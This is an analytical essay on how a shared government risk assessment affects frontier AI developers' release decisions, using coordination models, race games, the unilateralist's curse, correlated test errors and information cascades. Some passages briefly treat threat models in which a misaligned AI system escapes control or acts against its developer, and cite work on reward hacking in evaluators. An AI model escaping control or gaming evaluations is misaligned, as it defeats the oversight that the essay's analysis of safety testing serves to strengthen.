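Nobody has measured r for AI developers, so the value of 0.75 in the examples is an assumption. Measuring it would require seeing how a developer's choice changes with its expectations about its rivals while its evidence about risk stays the same. Similar release decisions aren't enough to measure r, because companies with the same evidence will tend to decide alike even if r is zero. There is some evidence about the sign of r, though, and it mostly suggests that r is positive.

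The most familiar reason for release decisions to move together is fear of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race game lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

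The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they hadn't registered in advance, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round. Their fullest regression, which covered 338 people, implies that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, in the regression's baseline case. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just chosen safely, but this was statistically significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

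So people in a race seem to follow a rival who takes risks. But these participants weren't running AI companies and had no government assessment, and the finding was unplanned, so it needs a second experiment to confirm it. The finding also can't be converted into a value of r, because r concerns what a developer expects its rivals to do rather than what it has just seen them do.

Developers' own safety policies are more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

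This clause belongs to version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 1 September 2026, when the company announced that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to that version's announcement. But the clause may not last, because Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a replacement.

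Anthropic's earlier policy was firmer. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under this policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. But the commitment wasn't quite unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the old policy contained language about revising key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

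Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, explicitly makes some of the company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has adopted some commitments intended to keep it in line with the recommendations "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

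The two policies make a company respond to its rivals in opposite circumstances. OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its requirements when a competitor is careless, but has no provision for making them stricter when a competitor is careful. Anthropic's conditional commitments apply when others are careful. A single r can't represent this difference, because it makes developers respond equally in both directions. If a common assessment is too optimistic, OpenAI's clause is more worrying, because one company could release a dangerous model based on the assessment, and that release could then give another company a reason to lower its requirements. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change in risk would be some protection if the confirmation didn't rely on the same assessment.

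The motive to match rivals may also vary with the type of risk. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help make novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, but its recommendation for the industry is higher and would probably require security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Rivals' actions affect Anthropic's decisions more in the second case than in the first.

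Other companies' policies contain similar clauses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria. They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. But they also found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to predict what a company would do. A clause that permits a developer to follow its rivals is evidence that r is probably above zero, but it doesn't show how large r is.

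A developer could also want others to make the same decision so that it isn't alone if the decision turns out to be wrong. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described this motive among investment managers in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, capable managers tend to receive the same information, while incapable ones receive noise. Observers therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability, which gives a manager who cares about reputation a reason to copy others.

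Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all safety teams are skilled. Skilled teams always reach the same conclusion and are right 80 per cent of the time, while unskilled teams in effect toss a coin. Two companies act on their teams' conclusions, and both release models that turn out to be dangerous. An observer who knew all this would think there was a 46 per cent chance that a given company's team was skilled. If only one company had released its model, the observer would think there was a 13 per cent chance that its team was skilled. A company that was right to hold back would also look better if the other had held back too, with a 65 per cent chance that its team was skilled rather than 53 per cent.

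A government assessment would make it easier for developers to act as their rivals do, because each would know what the others had been told. A company that followed the assessment could also share the blame with the government. If a company ignored a public warning and caused a disaster, it would look worse than one that had received no warning. Avoiding blame seems a plausible motive for AI companies' safety staff and executives, but Scharfstein and Stein's theory doesn't establish how strong it is for them.

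However, the profit from being different lowers r, and could even make it negative for a developer that is confident of its lead.

### Does anyone else benefit when developers agree?

Much of what a company gains by matching its rivals' release decisions is offset by what other companies lose. A company that releases when its rivals do keeps customers those rivals would otherwise have won, and one that looks more competent for agreeing with the majority makes the dissenter look less competent. Such gains raise r without raising r*, as in Morris and Shin's model. For r* to be positive, agreement must reduce harm or benefit the group.

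That happens most clearly when the least cautious developer determines how much danger there is. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer making some commitments alone. If one company paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet. It also has an interest in the argument, which releases it from a burdensome promise, but the argument could still be right.

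A simple calculation gives some idea of how large r* might be in such a case. Suppose five developers have equally precise, independent tests with normally distributed errors, and society's loss is the squared error of whichever developer chooses the lowest level of caution. The lowest of the five has an average squared error 1.8 times that of a single test. Spread among the developers therefore causes 1.8 times as much loss as a common error of the same size, which makes r* about 0.44. The best weight on an equally precise government test is then 0.64 rather than 0.5. With three developers r* would be about 0.22, and with ten about 0.63, because the lowest choice in a larger group tends to have a larger error.

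Five developers with a matching motive of 0.75 would still rely too much on the government's assessment, giving its score a weight of 0.8. But the assessment would be worse than having none only if its typical error were above about 42 points, compared with 14 when r* is zero. Even a fairly modest social value of agreement therefore makes Morris and Shin's result much less likely to apply.

It is easy to confuse the value of agreement with the value of caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down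 only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. (The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not estimates by Gan.)

This is a strong argument for a common rule if one accepts the scenario, but it doesn't show that r* is positive. The common rule helps because it makes every lab slower, and labs could agree perfectly while all releasing too early. The value of r* depends on whether labs should agree at a given average level of caution. If the total hazard is the sum of each lab's hazard, two labs that make opposite errors do as much damage as two that make the same error, and r* is zero.

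Angeletos and Pavan's investment example is a better model of restraint that works only if shared. If each company's caution prevents more harm when others are cautious too, then one company's restraint makes its rivals' caution more valuable. The company doesn't count that benefit, so r* is higher than the part of r that comes from this source. Some evidence suggests that developers think in these terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the frontier, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*), although it is easy to support a slowdown that nobody has yet had to carry out.

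Agreement can be harmful too. Suppose several companies adopt the same flawed safeguard because a government test has approved it. If the flaw comes to light, hospitals and banks that use one company's model can't just switch to another's. If the safeguards varied, some models would probably still be sound. Agreement would also be harmful if an assessment wrongly warned of danger. If every company followed it, the public would lose the whole benefit of a safe technology, while a single company that released its model anyway could supply much of that benefit. In these cases volatility does more harm than dispersion, and r* is negative.

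The sign of r* therefore probably depends on the type of harm. It is likely to be positive for cyberattacks and weapons, since an attacker needs only one weakly protected model, though only if that model is roughly as capable as the rest. For misalignment, r* could be positive or negative. A single model that escaped control might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which favours agreement on high standards, but a shared blind spot could leave society without any trustworthy system to fall back on. For ordinary failures in products that people depend on, r* is more likely to be negative.

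The developers' policies and the experiment suggest that r is positive, and the private gains from market share and reputation suggest that it often exceeds r*. If so, developers would rely too much on a common assessment. Net harm is a much stronger claim, since it requires both that r be more than halfway from r* to 1 and that the assessment be imprecise enough to meet the condition above. Net harm is most plausible where r* is zero or negative.

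### What if an assessment also shows who is ahead?

The government's score can inform developers about a rival's progress as well as about danger. A test of whether a model can take over a company's network, for example, measures an ability that rivals may want to match. When UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, it gave other developers evidence about both the hazard and OpenAI's progress. Likewise, the American "covered" designation indicates that a model is among the most capable at cyber tasks.

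Information about what a company can earn may do harm even if r and r* are both zero. Angeletos and Pavan show this with a case in which part of an investor's private return comes at other people's expense. Suppose a company learns from a test that each unit of effort it puts into some capability will earn it 10 and cost everyone else 8, and that k units of effort cost the company k²/2. The company puts in 10 units, which brings in 100 and costs 50. Other people lose 80, so society is 30 worse off. Without the test, the company would have had no reason to expect a profit and would have put in nothing. In this example, information does harm whenever each unit of effort costs other people more than half of what it earns the company, whether the information is public or private.

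An assessment can also change how hard companies compete. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The state with more capability left is more likely to win, but if the winner has neglected safety, a disaster may hurt both.

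When the states can see each other's capabilities, how careful they are depends on the gap between them. A state that sees it is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, so both can be careful. If they discover that they are close, each may give up safety for a small advantage. The paper's model includes an extreme case where the better performer always wins. In that case, with the paper's main setting for how much the states dislike losing to each other, a leader with a capability advantage of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1.44, has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the advantage is only 0.09, the chance is 90 per cent.

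Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was behind in a close contest, and Eisenhower made the delayed US satellite project a priority again.

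Averaged over possible gaps in capability, disaster is less likely when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless the race is very decisive, meaning that small leads in performance nearly always win. In the researchers' main numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.5 wins more than about 95 per cent of the time. It is hard to say whether the race between AI developers is that decisive. The researchers expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most frontier models are. But companies can share a market, unlike states racing for a decisive weapon, so a small lead may be worth less to them.

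Their model takes the states' capabilities as given and lets each choose its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms adjust their speed continually, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate that the firms don't control. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high, the firms can sustain restraint without a government, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint is possible.

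A common assessment could matter most in the middle range. Suppose profits would grow 20 per cent a year faster if both firms developed at full speed than if both stood still, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep pace with safety knowledge, they give up growth of 10 per cent a year but avoid the disaster risk. Both do better by pacing than by racing if the hazard of racing is at least 0.1 a year, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year. A credible shared estimate well above that figure could give each firm a reason to slow down and to expect its rival to do the same. A mistaken estimate well below it could lead both to race. Whether they would keep pace with safety knowledge also depends on how much each could gain by racing ahead alone.

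Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build up a longer lead before its rival responds. A shared assessment of unreleased models would let the rival respond sooner. But it could also show two firms that they were nearly level, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting. The assessment would be more likely to calm a race if each firm could slow down again as soon as it saw the other slow down.

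## If every developer follows one assessment, is a dangerous release more or less likely?

In the models so far, developers choose a level of caution on a scale, so a small error does a little harm and a larger one does more. A release decision is closer to yes or no. If a dangerous model falls short of the safety threshold by 10 points, a test error of 9 points in its favor would not change the decision, but an error of 11 points would lead to its release.

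In practice, developers can limit who gets a model and what it can do. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions, according to UN Today. In June 2026 it released a public version of Mythos, called Fable 5, with safeguards restricting its riskiest functions, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. But at each step the company still had to decide whether to go ahead.

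### Why does the least cautious developer decide?

In the first section's example, the true score is 60 and companies hold back at 50 or more. A company that uses only its own test therefore wrongly clears a release if its result is more than 10 points too low. With a typical error of 10 points, that happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five companies makes this mistake is 58 per cent.

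Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a risky act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone. If each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

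1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which approaches 1 as N grows. Nobody has to be selfish, and nobody's judgement has to be biased. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm.

AI developers also have commercial reasons to release, so their mistakes probably favour release. Regulation by insurance is one proposed answer to those incentives, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that even purely altruistic AI firms would face the curse. Competition can make the problem worse. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that fears catastrophe from a less careful rival has a stronger reason to release first, even if its own safety work is unfinished.

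Bostrom and colleagues suggested three remedies. One is for the actors to share their evidence. If the five companies averaged their test results, the chance of a wrong clearance would fall to 1.3 per cent. But sharing takes time, some of the evidence may itself be dangerous, and people who have seen the same facts can still disagree. Competition law may also be an obstacle, and the think tank CNAS (2026) wants policymakers to clarify when AI companies can share safety information.

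The second remedy doesn't require the actors to communicate. Each actor asks what it would believe if it were the only one who thought the act was a good idea, and sets a stricter standard accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, the best standard for each of four actors is one standard deviation stricter than for one actor alone. If true scores typically vary by 10 points around 50, a company in the example would release only if its own test score were below 40, rather than below 50.

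The third way to lift the curse is to defer to a group or an institution. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." With a majority vote, the five companies would release the dangerous model only about 3 per cent of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because there would be one chance of a mistake instead of several.

If every company follows a common assessment that is as accurate as one company's test, the chance of at least one wrong clearance falls from 58 per cent to 16 per cent, and it stays at 16 per cent however many companies join the industry.

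Developers get some of this benefit even if they follow the assessment only partly. If each gives the government's score half the weight, which is the most accurate weighting here, the chance that at least one releases the dangerous model falls to 24 per cent. With a weight of 0.8, it falls to 17 per cent, even though each company's own chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 8 per cent to 11. But the chance that all five release it rises from 0.4 per cent to about 6. Overreliance can therefore make a dangerous release less likely but an industry-wide failure much more likely.

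### How does the harm add up?

To see the trade-off with rounder numbers, suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. The table compares independent judgements with a single assessment that everyone follows and that has the same error rate.

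| Number of wrong clearances | Independent judgements | One assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 90% |
| One | 33% | 0 |
| Two | 7.3% | 0 |
| Three or four | 0.9% | 0 |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

At least one developer makes a mistake 41 per cent of the time with independent judgements and 10 per cent of the time with one assessment. The expected number of wrong clearances is 0.5 either way. The assessment hasn't removed any mistakes on average; it has gathered them into fewer, larger failures. (In the terms of the previous section, it has swapped dispersion for volatility.)

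Whether a shared assessment is better than independent judgments depends on how harm grows with the number of dangerous releases. Let h(k) be the harm from k dangerous releases. If all five developers follow an assessment with error rate q, the expected harm is q × h(5). If they judge independently, the expected harm is the average of h(k), weighted by the probabilities in the middle column. The two expected harms are equal when q is that average divided by h(5).

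| How harm adds up | Error rate at which the assessment breaks even |
|---|---|
| The first release does all the damage | 41% |
| Four releases do twice the damage of one | 20% |
| Every release does the same further damage | 10% |
| Disaster needs at least three releases | 0.9% |
| Disaster needs all five | 0.001% |

(The second row assumes that harm grows with the square root of the number of releases.)

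So if one release does all the damage, developers should follow a government test that is wrong four times as often as their own, provided the alternative is for each to act on its own test. If disaster requires all five releases, they shouldn't follow even a test that is wrong once in 10,000 cases. No plausible improvement in testing would make up the difference between these error rates, so the next question is how many releases real harms require.

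### Which dangers need only one release?

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, looks like the clearest case, because a thief who has one stolen model gains little from a second. Someone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that AI capabilities can be copied, stolen or independently rediscovered, so one company's restraint doesn't stop them from spreading.

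But a wrong clearance doesn't guarantee a theft. Suppose a company that wrongly thinks its model is harmless guards it too lightly, giving thieves a 20 per cent chance of stealing it. With independent judgements, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 per cent. If all five companies guard their models poorly because of one bad assessment, it is 67 per cent. The shared assessment is therefore safer than independent judgements only if its error rate is below 14 per cent, rather than 41. When each release is unlikely to cause the disaster on its own, extra releases add nearly as much risk as the first. The 41 per cent figure applies only if a single wrong clearance is almost certain to lead to disaster, as it might be if the company published the weights.

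Cyber misuse through a rented model probably falls between the first and third rows of harm, with a break-even rate of 10 to 41 per cent. An attacker needs only one weakly protected system, but a company that discovers the abuse can close accounts or withdraw the model, and the attacker must then find another. If all five companies have made the same mistake, other weakly protected models will be available. Their safeguards may also share the same flaw, so a trick that works on one model would work on the rest.

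It is harder to say how a shared assessment affects the risk of losing control of an AI system. If one misaligned system could escape and do irreparable damage, the number of other dangerous systems would hardly matter. But *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the wrong formula for the overall risk from many systems that might each act against their developer, because developers may see a failed attempt and react, perhaps by withdrawing every similar system. If companies also learned from one another's failed attempts, one developer's mistake could warn the others, whereas an error they all shared might lead several models to fail before anyone had time to respond.

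People could also lose control of AI gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how competition could lead people to hand more and more power to AI systems, even though each system does what its users intend. In that scenario, one company's mistake matters much less than the same mistake across the industry. The break-even rate could therefore be around 41 per cent or below 1 per cent, depending on which account of losing control is right.

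Relying on one assessment can also leave no developer able to warn the others. If four companies release a dangerous model and the fifth holds back because of its own tests, the fifth can explain why, show its evidence to officials and press its rivals to withdraw. Society loses that protection only if all five misjudge the model, which is 10,000 times as likely with one assessment as with independent judgements. But a warning has to come in time and persuade someone, and it cannot help once the model's weights have been stolen.

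A disaster can combine these patterns. The break-even rate is then the average of their rates, weighted by each pattern's share of the possible harm. If half of the harm comes with the first release and the other half only when nobody is left to warn of the danger, the break-even rate is about 20 per cent. For theft and cyber misuse, an assessment about as accurate as a company's own test probably does more good than harm, even if developers follow it blindly. That argument is much weaker for loss of control, where the government's error rate may also be higher.

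### What if a model has to pass both tests?

Developers could release a model only if both the government's assessment and their own tests clear it.

If errors are independent, each developer then wrongly clears a release 1 per cent of the time instead of 10. For at least one developer to wrongly clear it, the government must be wrong (probability 0.1) and at least one developer's own assessment must be wrong too (probability 0.41), which gives a 4.1 per cent chance. The chance that all five wrongly clear it is one in a million. The rule does better than either source alone in every row of the break-even table.

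Requiring two clearances also makes developers hold back more safe models. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 10 per cent of the time, a company that needs both clearances holds back 19 per cent of its safe models. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and each dangerous release adds the same amount of damage. Developers are then better off under this rule than relying on their own tests if wrongly clearing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That seems likely for weapons or loss of control but not for ordinary product faults.

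Bostrom and colleagues also described this drawback. When any one of several actors can block a good initiative, it happens too rarely, by the same arithmetic that makes a bad initiative happen too often when any one of them can launch it. If a developer also needed clearance from a second government, with the same error rate and independent errors, it would hold back 27 per cent of its safe models.

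With independent judgements, all five companies hold back a safe model only 0.001 per cent of the time, so the public nearly always gets the technology from someone. Under either the assessment alone or the both-must-clear rule, all five hold it back about 10 per cent of the time, because one false alarm in the shared assessment stops everyone. This is the strongest argument for leaving room for dissent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the argument more broadly, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubted that a principle of conformity would have improved history. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

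They replied that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that other pressures to conform may have kept unilateral action rare. Freitas-Groff (2017) suggests in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that people's habit of conforming may already offset the curse. Developers' motive to match their rivals could also offset it, but only if the rivals are holding back. If the rivals are releasing, that motive encourages developers to release too.

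The rule also depends on whether developers are willing to use it. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on called for mandatory government evaluation, but the evaluator couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

### How much do correlated errors spoil the rule?

The 4.1 per cent figure is based on the assumption that a company's test is no more likely to fail when the government's fails. A voting model in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) offers a way to relax that assumption. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses independent judgement. If everyone is equally accurate, the correlation between any two voters' errors is π², and the correlation between each voter's errors and the leader's is π.

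Suppose the government is the leader and π is 0.5. This could mean that a company copies the government's result half the time, or that its own test repeats the government's flaws half the time. The arithmetic is the same either way.

| Release rule | At least one wrong clearance | All five wrong | Safe models each developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test, independent errors | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
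| Own test, π = 0.5 | 30% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Assessment alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must clear, independent errors | 4.1% | 0.0001% | 19% |
| Both must clear, π = 0.5 | 9.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

If one dangerous release is enough to do all the damage, the rule loses nearly all of its advantage over the assessment alone when the government's and companies' tests tend to fail together. When the government's test fails, each company's test now fails 55 per cent of the time, so at least one of the five almost always fails too. The rule still helps a lot against an industry-wide failure, and it can't produce more wrong clearances than the assessment alone, because the government has to clear every model.

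Correlated errors among the companies matter much less if the government's errors are independent of theirs. Suppose each company copies the same other source, such as a popular industry test, half the time. At least one company's wrong clearance then gets past both checks only 3 per cent of the time, and all five companies' wrong clearances do so 0.05 per cent of the time. For this rule, a government test that works differently from the industry's is more useful than variety among the companies.

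These figures may still understate the chance that all five companies fail together. Suppose that one time in four the companies are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two is 0.25, as in the second row of the table, but all five now fail 2.5 per cent of the time, five times as often. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs can't determine the chance that everyone is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 AI models in its sample failed 5.2 per cent of the maths problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. This result rests on just 17 problems, though, and the gap nearly vanished on a multiple-choice science test.

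Nobody has published the correlation between government and company tests of dangerous capabilities. The nearest measurements are of AI models that judge text, which are relevant if governments and companies both use such models to grade their tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 91 per cent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

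Some of this may only mean that certain questions are hard for everybody, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions about a similar result. In Kohli's main dataset, however, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items. If government and company tests are about as correlated as these judges, the result of the both-must-clear rule will be closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it.

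Hiring a different evaluator may not fix this. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve an action if two of them agree. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they wrongly approved the action 97 per cent of the time, and using differently labelled models made almost no difference. Separate sources of evidence cut the figure to 7 per cent, and requiring all three to agree cut it to 0.1 per cent. The researchers programmed the failures, so these numbers illustrate the logic rather than measure any real system.

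### Can more reviewers make up for shared evidence?

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for trusting a group's majority judgment. If each member is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If five developers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time.

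*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) considers juries whose members all interpret one body of evidence, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding jurors doesn't make the hair any less misleading. The paper shows that a larger jury gets closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but its chance of reaching the right verdict can't, in the limit, exceed the chance that the evidence points the right way.

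Suppose half of all models at some level are dangerous, and a government report misleads even its best readers 10 per cent of the time. If a thousand experts read the report and all conclude that the model is safe, there is still a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. A government that wanted to be 95 per cent sure could never become so by adding readers. Five independent tests of the same quality, all favourable, would reduce the chance of danger to about one in 59,000. Even one that agreed with the report would reduce it to 1.2 per cent.

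Unlike that jury, developers with their own tests can outvote a bad assessment if they don't follow it too often. Karge gives a limit on π below which the majority still becomes reliable as the group grows. For voters who are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.44. Above it, a wrong assessment makes each developer more likely to be wrong than right, and adding developers makes the majority more likely to repeat the mistake.

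## Does a common assessment reduce the evidence developers gather and reveal?

In most of the examples so far, each developer has had a fixed amount of private evidence. But an assessment that everyone sees can also change how much evidence developers gather and how much of it others can learn about. A developer might not run its tests at all, or it might run them and then do what it would have done without them, in which case its rivals learn nothing about the results from its decision.

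### How can a test result disappear from view?

Some patients waiting for a transplant refuse a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of about thirty years of research, gives this as an example of social learning. If enough people reason this way, they create an information cascade, a sequence in which people copy earlier choices or a public signal regardless of their own evidence. A cascade doesn't require anyone to want to match others, so it can happen even if the matching motive, r, is zero.

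Suppose that models at a new capability level are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each developer has a test that is right 70 per cent of the time. The tests' errors are independent. The developers decide one after another whether to release, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them.

The first developer to decide follows its own test result, so the second can infer that result from the decision. If the second developer's result agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the two results cancel out and it may as well choose at random. If both release, a third developer knows that the first had a favourable result and that the second probably did too. That is enough to outweigh one unfavourable result of its own, so it releases regardless of what its test shows. Its decision therefore tells the fourth developer nothing new, which leaves the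 fourth and every later developer in the same position as the third.

The first two developers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. (The 0.85 is the 0.7 chance that the second test is right, plus half of the 0.3 chance that it is wrong and the coin decides.) Otherwise they split, their results cancel out, and the process starts again. The chance that later developers settle on the right answer is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75 per cent. For a test that is right with probability p, the same steps give

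p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)],

which is the formula in the review.

So watching other developers without seeing their test results is only a little better than relying on one test. The majority result of five independent tests would be right 84 per cent of the time, and if many developers tested in turn and could see one another's results, they would eventually be almost certain of the answer.

Now suppose that, before any developer decides, a government gives them all an assessment that is right 71 per cent of the time. A developer whose own test disagrees with the assessment will still follow it, because the test is right only 70 per cent of the time. Since every developer follows the assessment, their decisions reveal nothing about their test results, and each developer is right 71 per cent of the time.

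With the public signal, the first two developers go from 70 per cent to 71, the third and fourth fall from 74 per cent to 71, and the fifth falls from 75 per cent to 71. Bikhchandani and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that everyone is worse off than without the signal. The average for all five falls from about 73 per cent to 71, which is a small loss compared with how far they remain below the 84 per cent they could have had by pooling their tests.

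Strangely, a slightly worse assessment would have been better, as the table shows.

| Accuracy of the assessment | Accuracy of later developers' decisions |
|---|---|
| No assessment | 75% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 69% | 80% |
| 71% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the assessment is right 69 per cent of the time, a developer whose test disagrees with it follows the test, so the first decision still reveals a test result. At 71 per cent, every developer follows the assessment whatever its own test shows, so decisions reveal no test results. The assessment is worse than no assessment only if its accuracy is between 70 and 75 per cent. The drop in revealed evidence is sudden partly because the model's tests give only yes-or-no results. Real tests give stronger and weaker results, and a developer with a very alarming one might hold back even after a favourable assessment.

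The harm also depends on what would have happened without a common assessment. If the first company to decide has tests known to be right 71 per cent of the time, everyone else will follow it, and the industry's accuracy will stay at 71 per cent even without a government assessment.

### What would bring the hidden evidence out?

A cascade is easy to break because it is based on little evidence. When two developers have released and the rest are copying them, the copiers' belief is right only 75 per cent of the time, so a company with a test that is right 80 per cent of the time would act on its own result. A test that is right 72 per cent of the time would be enough to break the cascade started by the assessment that is right 71 per cent of the time.

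Publishing the test results works better. If all five developers published theirs, and each weighed all the results together with the government's assessment, they would be right slightly more than 84 per cent of the time. The assessment helps a little in this case, whereas it did harm when developers could see only one another's decisions.

The details of a release can also reveal some of a developer's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't occur if every small change in a person's evidence leads to a small change in what they do. A developer that chooses how many customers to admit and which functions to restrict shows its rivals more of what it has learned than one that chooses only whether to release.

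But adding a single halfway option can make things worse. Suppose that full release is right for a safe model, holding back is right for a dangerous one, and limited release is halfway between them. Suppose also that the two extremes are one unit apart and the loss is the square of the distance from the right choice. If a test is right 70 per cent of the time, choosing the extreme it indicates has an expected loss of 0.3, while a limited release has a loss of 0.25. Every developer therefore chooses a limited release whatever its test shows, so the others can't learn its test result from its choice.

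Visible outcomes can also end a cascade, but they are more likely to correct a mistaken release than mistaken caution. If several companies wrongly release dangerous models, someone may misuse one and expose the error, but if they all withhold safe models, they have no release from which to learn that the models were safe.

The possibility of change can be enough to make a developer go back to its own test. A developer would stop following the 71 per cent assessment if there were a 5 per cent chance that the question had been reset, making safe and dangerous equally likely again. For a cascade based on two earlier releases, the chance would have to be about 21 per cent. New models and safeguards appear often enough that a cascade among AI developers probably wouldn't last long, unless people kept applying an old assessment to new models.

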